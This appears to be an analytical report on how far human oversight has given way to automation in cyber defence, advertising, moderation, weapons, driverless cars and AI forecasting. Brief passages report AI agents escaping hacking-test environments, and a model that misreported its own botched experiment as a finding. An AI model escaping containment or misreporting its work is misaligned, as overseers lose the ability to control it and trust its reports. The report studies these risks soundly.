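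On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described a broader shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". According to the FBI, the campaigns began in October or earlier and had reached several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. Earlier that week the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). None of the three agencies published a count of attacks, so the size of the increase is unknown.

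### Why defenders automate when attackers do

Someone who breaks into one computer usually tries to move on to others, and the damage is much easier to limit before that happens. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminals took 29 minutes on average to reach another computer in 2025, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. In one break-in, they began copying data out within four minutes.

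At least half of the organisations surveyed in *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) would be too late against an average intruder, even if they detected the break-in immediately. Asked how long they usually took to get from detecting a threat to containing it, 51 percent answered hours or longer, 40 percent minutes and only 3 percent seconds.

Suppose a program sees suspicious activity in an account and can either disable it at once or wait for a person. Waiting is costly if the attack is real, and disabling the account is costly if it is not. The program should act without asking when

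p > D ÷ (D + L)

where p is the probability that the attack is real, D is the cost of disabling an innocent account, and L is the extra loss from letting a real attack continue while someone decides. To use invented figures, let D be $100,000. If the intruder is slow and waiting adds only $25,000 to the loss, the program should act alone only when it is more than 80 percent sure. If the intruder is fast and waiting adds $400,000, the threshold drops to 20 percent.

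The program is no more accurate in the second case, but the company has reason to act on much weaker evidence, and doing so will disable more innocent accounts. Faster attacks can therefore lead companies to remove people from the decision, much as competition does in trading.

The FBI recommends automating the core containment steps, such as cancelling stolen passwords and isolating affected machines, and having staff review them afterwards. But it says that a company's own AI tool that reads outside material, such as invoices or emails, should not be able to make payments or change records without a person's approval. A payment to a criminal may be impossible to recover, while an isolated computer can be reconnected within minutes.

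Attackers have an advantage here because mistakes do them little harm. An attacker's agent is still useful if it fails against 29 organisations and succeeds against one, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down one system in 30 could soon lose its permissions. Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on.

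### How much defence runs without approval

Software has long handled routine blocking alone. Microsoft (2025) reported blocking 4.5 million new malicious files and analysing 38 million signs of risky logins on an average day. To review all of these, each of its 34,000 full-time-equivalent security engineers would have had to handle 1,250 a day, or one every 23 seconds of an eight-hour shift. That excludes the roughly 5 billion emails Microsoft screened daily.

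People still approve most of the bigger steps. In a survey for Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 14 percent of security professionals said their AI could take some corrective action alone, 70 percent said it needed a person's approval, and 13 percent said it only made recommendations. Among chief security officers, 18 percent reported that AI acted alone, compared with 9 percent of the analysts doing the work, so some managers may overestimate how much they have automated.

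*AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn't* (2026), an article by the automation company Tines in Cybersecurity Dive, gives the example of an AI agent that suspects criminals have taken over an account that helps process payments. The agent may be right, but disabling the account could stop customers from buying anything, and the security team often doesn't know what disruption the business would accept. Of the 70 people Tines surveyed, 64 percent used AI to detect threats and 26 percent used it to contain them.

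Doubts about accuracy also hold back automation. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), only 30 percent of those using AI to investigate alerts said its verdicts matched an experienced analyst's at least nine times in ten. Fifty-seven percent required a person to review every verdict before closing a case.

Faster attacks had not made full automation more common by 2025. Lemon found that the share of organisations with fully automated response fell from 16 to 13 percent in a year, and the share responding within seconds fell from 8 to 3 percent. He attributes the declines to false alarms and fear of disrupting the business. They count against the idea that competition quickly forces people out, though the survey predates the attacks of autumn 2026. In the Tines survey, 91 percent of respondents planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027.

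Companies that sell security products produced most of these figures, and the surveys disagree even on how many teams use AI. SANS (2026), a training institute, reported that 79 percent of security operations centres used AI tools, but only 36 percent had built them into a defined workflow. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) cites research by the company Flashpoint suggesting that just 25 percent of security teams had actively deployed AI. A team whose analysts paste alerts into a chatbot might count as using AI in one survey but not in another.

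Records of what AI did are also incomplete. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 technology and security managers. Seventy percent said their organisations now let AI make decisions that had needed a person's approval a year earlier, but only 49 percent said they could see and audit everything their agents did.

### A bad update and escaped agents

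On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its security software, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. It was the largest accident on record in automated defence, and it involved no attacker or AI agent. An automatic check should have caught the fault but had a bug. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix machines that had already crashed and could not restart. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

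Security software needs deep access to a computer to stop an intruder, so its mistakes can do as much damage as an attack. CrowdStrike used to send updates for detecting new threats to all customers at once because those threats spread quickly. After a faulty update crashed customers' computers, the company began sending them out in stages, which gives someone time to notice a fault but leaves the last customers unprotected for longer.

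AI developers face a related problem when they test how well their models can hack. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents left test environments and reached other systems. By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts this kind of research.

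These escapes concern overall control more than supervision of single actions, because a test environment protects nobody if the agent can get out.

### From page load to advertisement

Advertisers once bought space in bulk. A buyer and a publisher would agree on a price for a million views, say, and both knew roughly where the advertisement would appear. Automated auctions sell each view separately while the page loads. Timings vary, but a fast auction might go like this:

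1. At 0 milliseconds, a reader opens a news page. The browser asks for an advertisement to fill a space on it.
2. By about 20 milliseconds, an advertising exchange has received the request and sent it to dozens of bidding programs. The message describes the page, the device and the reader's rough location, and often includes a code that identifies the reader.
3. By about 120 milliseconds, the programs have estimated how likely the reader is to buy something and have sent their bids. The exchange sets a deadline, commonly around 100 milliseconds, and ignores late answers.
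4. By about 125 milliseconds, the exchange has discarded bids that break the publisher's rules and picked the highest of the rest.
5. By about 300 milliseconds, the browser has downloaded the winning advertisement and displayed it.

Some publishers first collect bids from several exchanges in the reader's browser, which can add a second or more. Without that step, the auction takes about a fifth of the time a chess grandmaster needs to notice checkmate.

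A simple bidding program multiplies two numbers:

bid = probability of a sale × profit from a sale

If a shoe shop earns $40 on a sale and the program estimates that this reader has a 1 in 5,000 chance of buying, the view is worth 0.8 cents. For a reader who looked at the same shoes yesterday, the chance might be 1 in 500 and the bid 8 cents. Checking either bid for ten seconds would cost more in wages than the view is worth, so nobody would pay a person to check each bid even if the page could load later.

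The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which campaigns against this system, estimated in 2022 that the system broadcast data about people in the United States and Europe 178 trillion times a year, or more than 5 million times a second. One auction can involve many broadcasts, so the number of advertisements is much smaller.

### What advertisers still decide and can inspect

Platforms have also automated campaign-wide decisions that advertisers used to make. In Performance Max, which Google launched in 2021, an advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, text and images. Google's software then sets the bids, divides the budget between search, YouTube and other services, and combines the text and images into advertisements. Meta's Advantage+ chooses the audience. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Meta aimed to let businesses provide only a product image and a budget, and have AI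 do the rest, by the end of 2026.

Advertisers can still cap spending, stop a campaign at any time and exclude some websites or search terms. Google did not show Performance Max customers how their results differed between its services until 2025. Advertisers can see how many sales the platform credits to the ads it shows, but they usually need a separate experiment to find out how many of those customers would have bought anyway.

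On the open web, advertising records can be too long for a person to read. A 2023 study by the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, found that the average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, and that sites built mainly to carry advertising took 15 percent of the money. In Britain, the accounting firm PwC tried in 2020 to trace 267 million advertisements from buyer to publisher and could match only 12 percent of them. It could not account for 15 percent of what advertisers had spent. Better records helped reduce that share to around 3 percent when PwC repeated the study about two years later.

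Some advertising accidents resemble those in trading. In December 2018 a Google employee mistakenly bought real advertising space during a training exercise, at many times the usual price. Blank yellow rectangles appeared on websites and apps for about 45 minutes, and the Financial Times put the cost at around $10 million. Google paid the publishers. In 2024 The Verge reported that Meta's automated system had spent most of some advertisers' daily budgets within a few hours, with poor results.

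Other failures lasted longer because the advertiser and the platform had no reason to complain. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook let advertisers target people interested in "Jew hater". Software had generated the category from what users typed into their profiles, and nobody at the company seems to have noticed. Facebook approved ProPublica's test advertisements within 15 minutes.

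Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected earning about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too inclusive. According to the documents Reuters saw, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud. If the reported threshold is accurate, managers kept overall control and deliberately chose how much fraud to let through, leaving other people to bear the losses.

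### Automated moderation

A platform's software typically scores each new post on how likely it is to break a rule. The platform automatically removes posts with very high scores, sends doubtful ones to human reviewers and leaves the rest up. Managers set the cut-offs, so they can control how often the system wrongly removes posts or leaves up ones that break the rules, without reviewing individual posts themselves.

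TikTok reported removing 211 million videos in the first quarter of 2025, about 0.9 percent of all uploads. Software removed 184 million of them (87 percent) without human involvement. The figures imply roughly 260 million uploads a day. Watching each for 30 seconds would take about 270,000 people working eight-hour days, several times the roughly 40,000 that TikTok said it employed on safety.

Since 2023, EU law has required large platforms to record nearly every decision to restrict content in a public database and to state whether software made the decision. Drolsbach and Pröllochs analysed 156 million records from the first two months and found that platforms had detected and decided most cases automatically, though X, formerly Twitter, claimed to use only human moderators. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci then compared 353 million records with the platforms' own reports and found many inconsistencies,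 most of all at X. The database is therefore reasonable evidence that automation is the norm, but it can't reliably show the exact share of decisions that are automated. It also leaves out decisions to keep a post up, which are far more numerous and which people review even less often.

When the pandemic sent its moderators home in 2020, YouTube let software remove more videos without human review and accepted that the software would make more mistakes. Removals nearly doubled between the first and second quarters, to 11.4 million. Appeals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from a quarter to about half. YouTube brought back more human review that autumn.

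Users challenged about 165 million platform decisions over roughly two years, and platforms reversed some 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission. That percentage can't be taken as the overall error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal and many others never do. Meta gave a more direct estimate in January 2025, saying that one or two in ten of its removals may have been mistakes. It was removing millions of posts a day, so that could mean hundreds of thousands of mistakes daily. Meta responded by limiting automatic removal to the most serious violations and waiting for user reports before acting on the rest.

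Platforms can restore a removed post in seconds, but the post may already have lost its audience. Losing an account can be worse. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google had closed a father's account after its software flagged photographs he had taken of his son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account.

Missed posts can do irreversible damage. In March 2019 a gunman broadcast his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook's software did not recognise the video, which resembled little it had processed before, and the first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Over the next 24 hours, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies, 1.2 million of them before anyone could view them. Automation worked fairly well on these copies, which were too numerous for people to handle alone.

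### Whether the loss was tolerable

Advertising has lost action-by-action supervision only in a narrow sense. People never approved individual ad views, because they used to buy them by the million, and a single view costs less than a cent, so it hardly counts as a consequential action. Campaigns are consequential, and people still start, fund and stop them. But platforms now choose the audience and write the text, so advertisers approve fewer of the decisions that matter.

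Removing a post affects a particular person, and on the largest platforms software makes most removals before anyone reviews the post. This is a clearer loss of human oversight, and people noticed the results. Large companies pulled their advertising from YouTube in 2017 after it appeared beside extremist videos, and the EU passed a law giving users a right to appeal. The law does not require a person to approve each removal, but it forbids platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. As in trading, regulators accepted that people would not see most actions and asked for records and a remedy afterwards.

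Both sectors support the forecast that digital work will lose human oversight early, although most of the software involved was built to score or bid and was not an AI agent. They also show that this loss can be tolerable when each mistake is small and reversible. This is limited reassurance, because the companies that decided how much to automate did not suffer most of the harm from errors. Unlike a trading firm, a platform with a faulty filter may lose nothing when a user falls for a scam or disappears from the site.

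Cybersecurity fits the forecast less well. Attackers move as fast as anything in advertising, but most defenders still get a person's approval before taking a step that could interrupt the business.

| | Cyber defence | Online advertising | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of decisions | Under a second for many blocks, minutes to hours for containment | About 100 milliseconds for an auction | Often seconds for software, hours or days for people |
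| Share no person sees beforehand | Nearly all routine blocks, a minority of containment steps | Practically all auctions | 87% of TikTok's video removals in early 2025 |
| What people can undo | Most blocks and shutdowns, but not stolen data or lost business | Spending, through refunds, but not a view or a scam | Most removals, but not lost audiences or harm from missed posts |
| Who can stop the system | The organisation or its security supplier | The advertiser for a campaign, the platform for everything | The platform, under pressure from regulators |
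| Accident on record | CrowdStrike's faulty update, 2024 | Google's mistaken purchase, 2018 | The Christchurch broadcast, 2019 |
| Action-by-action supervision | Lost for routine blocks, mostly kept for containment | Absent for auctions, weakening for campaigns | Lost on the largest platforms |
| Overall control | Mostly kept, with gaps in the records | Kept by platforms, weaker for advertisers | Kept by platforms, weak for users |

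## Physical systems that already act without human approval

Physical machines took consequential actions without human approval long before AI agents existed. Missile batteries can fire by themselves, attack drones can finish a strike after losing contact with their operators, taxis drive without drivers, and devices on the power grid disconnect faulty lines before anyone knows about the fault. These are the strongest counterexamples to the forecast that digital work will lose human oversight first.

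### Missile defence

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at those it classifies as threats. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for over 35 years, describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only after an operator authorises the launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

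The Army adapted Patriot's automatic mode from an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Lower airspace is more crowded and ambiguous, so when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That instruction changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. Hawley explains that engaging such a missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to take part directly.

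During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, killing the three crew members aboard the aircraft (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*).

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the descending jet matched Patriot's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification system had a fault unknown to its crew. The Patriot battery's crew could not see the wider air picture because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had about a minute to decide, and fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

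People made the decision to shoot down the Tornado jet, much as a trader approved Citigroup's mistaken order. The Army had trained the crew that fired to react quickly and trust the system, and US Central Command found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Commanders then improvised a second check by keeping launchers on standby. Some days later, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18. The second check worked only if the person in charge remembered which mode the batteries were in.

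The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US military, noted that the nine enemy missiles flew among about 41,000 friendly flights. Patriot's two mistakes amounted to about one in every 20,000 friendly flights, yet they made up 18 percent of its engagements. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that operators' training never included this information. The board recommended giving operators more control.

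In automatic mode, Patriot fires without human approval, and a minute is barely enough time for operators to intervene. They could still stop it from firing by taking the launchers out of ready status. Patriot also failed the test of timely explanation in 2003, because it shot down an F-18 before anyone had worked out why it had shot down a Tornado.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

The operator of a small attack drone usually watches video from its camera and steers it by radio. A jammer drowns out the radio signal with noise. The signal is often weakest just before impact, when the drone is low and hills or buildings block it, so a drone that needs steering to the end may miss.

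Designers can solve this by attaching a module with a camera and a chip, as a speaker explains in *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, an event at the Washington think tank CSIS. The operator finds a target and locks on to it. The chip then tracks the target on camera and steers the drone towards it without a link. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the drone steers itself for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, that takes 4 to 36 seconds. Such drones often needed one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine.

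Some drones avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot affect, so the operator keeps control until impact. CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes these simpler drones as dominating the battlefield while AI targeting still mistook glinting puddles for vehicles.

There is good evidence that both kinds of drone are in use, but not of how many attacks they complete automatically. *Ukranian Drones*, a magazine report, describes a 2025 strike in which a semi-autonomous drone called the Bumblebee hit a warehouse that human-piloted drones had missed, and says drones with autonomous features were in daily combat use by then. According to the manufacturer's pamphlet, the Bumblebee has made more than 1,000 combat flights. The newsletter Trench Art reports that automatic guidance spread widely among short-range Ukrainian drones in 2025 and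 reached larger, longer-range ones in 2026.

The only available count of AI-enabled drones is second-hand and probably refers to 2024. Prometheusroot's *Kateryna Bondar*, a profile of a CSIS researcher, credits her with an estimate of about 10,000 out of nearly 2 million drones, or half a percent. The share has probably risen a lot since. Ukraine's former defence minister said that drones make 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but that figure includes drones that people steer all the way, so it doesn't measure autonomy.

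Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and attack targets on their own, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report from June, still describes people flying the drones until neural networks take over for the final stretch. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), published in September by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, gives a similar account. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year, according to Kakissis's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

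A person therefore still approves most of these attacks by choosing the target. Once the link is lost, nobody can react or stop the drone if a civilian walks into view. Mistakes are also hard to explain, because the drone destroys itself along with anything it recorded.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). If it kept February's ratio of about 43 cars to each remote worker on duty, it would then need about 470 on duty at any time.

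These workers do not watch the cars continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that a car sends a question when its software needs help, and that the software can reject the answer. Some US staff can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 miles an hour, but Waymo told Congress they had done this only in training, The Star reported. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. All seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

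Asking a person does not always make a driverless car safer. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators. No one was hit. In another case, a Waymo car braked but struck a child, who had minor injuries. The NTSB reports that after the collision a remote worker called the emergency services and directed the car to the curb.

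During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and some asked a human for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that these requests created a backlog for reviewers and that waiting cars added to the congestion. The company kept overall control by pausing the service and telling its cars to pull over. But it also changed the software so that cars would ask less often and cross dark junctions "more decisively", and described the confirmation checks as a precaution from its early days that no longer suited its scale.

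Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Remote help may therefore be unavailable when cars need it most. Some stalled taxis blocked others, and Stanford CIS suggests that such jams are hard to clear if remote staff handle each car separately.

US companies must report a driverless car's crash within five days of learning about it if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or a vehicle needs towing. They report less serious crashes monthly. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, sets out these rules, which apply only to physical impacts. Companies need not report a car that drives past a school bus without hitting anything, and in Austin the school district reported the cars. Share-trading regulators,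 by contrast, can look up every order, including those that did no harm.

Driverless taxis steer and brake without human approval, and a remote worker could not react in time to a sudden swerve. But companies can halt their fleets, and investigators can usually reconstruct what a car did, though this may take weeks.

### Relays on the power grid

When a tree touches a power line, the current can jump to many times its normal level and damage equipment within seconds. One common type of protective relay measures the line's voltage and current and opens a circuit breaker if

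voltage ÷ current < setting

Suppose a line normally runs at 200,000 volts and 1,000 amps, a ratio of voltage to current of 200 ohms. In a fault, the voltage drops to 40,000 volts and the current rises to 10,000 amps, so the ratio falls to 4 ohms. If engineers have set the relay to act below 8 ohms, it disconnects the line, typically within about a tenth of a second.

When a protective relay disconnects a power line, no one sees the action beforehand or could react in time, yet hardly anyone calls this a loss of oversight. One reason is that people never did this job. A better reason is that an engineer who knows the relay's setting can calculate what it will do at any voltage and current, so approving the rule is almost as good as approving each action. Disconnecting the line is also the only thing the relay can do, and people can usually reconnect it. Control-room staff can take a relay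 out of service, and engineers can read its records afterwards.

A driverless car has no equivalent setting. Its software learned much of its behaviour from examples and responds to camera images that never repeat exactly. Engineers can test it in many situations, but they cannot calculate what it will do in all the others. Losing supervision of individual actions matters more for the car because the people who approved its software know less about what they approved.

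Fixed rules can still go wrong. People wrote Patriot's criteria for recognising a missile, but a flight path is much weaker evidence of what an object is than a voltage is of an electrical fault. Relays acting together can also have effects their owners did not intend. In August 2003 a relay in Ohio treated a heavy load and low voltage as a fault and disconnected a sound line. Power shifted to other lines, more relays disconnected those, and within minutes about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost electricity. Most of the relays did what engineers had set them to do but, as in the Flash Crash, rules that were sensible individually caused a failure when they interacted.

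### What slows physical systems and what speeds them up

Cost slows the spread of driverless taxis far more than it slows the spread of software. Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October, partly to pay for 16,000 more cars. Small drones are cheap enough that cost hardly holds them back.

Visible harm probably does more to restrain these systems. Anyone can see a driverless taxi blocking a fire engine, and Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that in July the head of NHTSA told companies to fix a "clear pattern" of such interference. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway trips after some drove through construction zones at speed. Liability adds to the pressure, because a crash has an obvious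 victim and a driverless taxi company cannot blame a driver. By contrast, an online advertiser who loses money to a faulty algorithm may never find out.

US manufacturers certify their own cars, so certification slows them less than one might expect. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification the same day, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). NHTSA also wants to drop the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless cars. It plans standards for how such cars behave, but its only target is to finish them before President Trump's term ends.

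Armies may remove people from the control of physical systems because an operator can lose contact with a drone at any moment and is in danger while flying it. CSIS's *Drones and AI on the Ukrainian Battlefield* describes Ukraine's use of AI to reduce soldiers' direct involvement. Most office work lacks these pressures, and companies remove people from digital work mainly because people are slow and expensive.

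The claim that human oversight will be lost first in digital domains is wrong for automation in general, because relays and missile batteries acted without human approval before programs took over trading. It is doubtful even for AI agents. If self-driving software counts as an agent, driverless taxis have probably already operated for a year without people seeing most consequential actions or being able to stop them in time. However, Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week in early 2026, while Americans drive roughly 60 billion, so driving as a whole is far from losing this supervision. It is more defensible to make the narrower claim that digital work will lose supervision across whole sectors sooner, while physical work loses it first in niches where people are too slow, too far away or in too much danger.

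## Forecasts and expert surveys of AI autonomy

Forecasters have published many predictions of when AI will be able to do long, difficult work alone, but hardly any of when people will stop checking that work. Predictions about ability can still help estimate when people might stop supervising AI, if combined with an estimate of how long people will wait before letting a capable AI work unsupervised.

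### What an expert panel expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, members of the public, and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these median answers from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May.

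| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software tasks AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, if that happens before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |

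The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that costs at most five times as much as human labour and outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that they would agree by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

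Panel members were predicting what the panel would agree on, which may lag behind what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report after critics objected to how it presented answers to a question of this kind, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

None of these questions is about supervision. A company could buy a system that met the definition and still make it ask permission before every action. The best-known question on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has the same limitation. It is about when a general AI system will pass a set of tests that includes assembling a complicated model car.

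### METR's measure of task length

Two of the panel's questions use a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and uses the time they take as a measure of difficulty, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

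odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how steeply the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) gives a doubling time of about seven months for the longer record from 2019. In a year, a task length of one week would grow to about ten weeks at the faster rate and to just over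 three at the slower one.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. The version of the test that METR introduced in January has 31 tasks longer than eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

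Equal multiples in task length may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

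### Why ability is different from permission

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, and METR rejects the common reading of it as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete, so a supervisor who checks in once a day may find that an agent has already done work that would take a person several days.

An even chance of success is also far too low for most unsupervised work. A company saves money by skipping a check if

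chance of an error × cost of an error < cost of a check

assuming the check would have caught the error. If a check costs $50 and an error costs $1,000, the agent has to be right more than 95 percent of the time. If an error costs $100,000, it has to be right more than 99.95 percent of the time. Two sectors could use the same model for equally difficult work and have good reason to stop checking it years apart.

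METR's curve allows a rough estimate of how many years agents would need to become highly reliable on long tasks. Suppose β is 1 and an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours. It would succeed 80 percent of the time on ten-hour tasks, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. To reach 99 percent on 40-hour tasks, its horizon would have to grow 99-fold, which would take about two years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and nearly four years if it doubles every seven. This calculation extrapolates the curve well beyond the range METR has tested. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, but it expects them to follow a similar trend.

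People can also let a system act on its own before it is very capable. Advertisers let simple programs set their bids because each mistake cost a fraction of a cent, whereas users of coding agents often give the agents less freedom than the agents could handle.

### Results on real work

METR's software tasks have clear instructions and an automatic way to check the answer, which most jobs lack. The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, for which clients paid professionals a total of $144,000. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

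The best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects to a professional standard when the index began in October 2025, and 16.1 percent about eight months later, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. A client who gave Fable 5.2 all 240 projects would get about 99 results as good as a professional's and 141 that were worse. The client would have to examine every result to find the worse ones, so checking is still necessary despite this rapid progress.

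The research group Epoch AI set a stricter test by giving models its own staff's work and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as an important finding about those models. A manager who read only the conclusion could easily have believed it.

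*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's staff standard on any task in results published in November. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes them poorly suited to approving work in a person's place.

The gap between 41 percent on the Remote Labor Index and zero at Epoch probably has to do with context. A freelancer gets a self-contained assignment, while Epoch's employees know a lot about its methods and style that nobody has written down. Models are also weak at judgement. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

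Epoch, however, already partly automates one task, basic chart-making. Hong and colleagues dropped it from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. "Usually" is well short of 99 percent of the time, but a bad chart is easy to redo.

### The dispute over speed

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to rearrange their work around a new technology. They also expect controlling AI to take up a growing share of people's jobs. If they are right, better AI would create more work for supervisors.

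Forecasters who expect rapid change focus on AI research, where better AI could help build still better AI. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a discussion Patel hosted in November between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo puts the chance that an "intelligence explosion" will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50 percent. Erdil puts it at about 20 percent.

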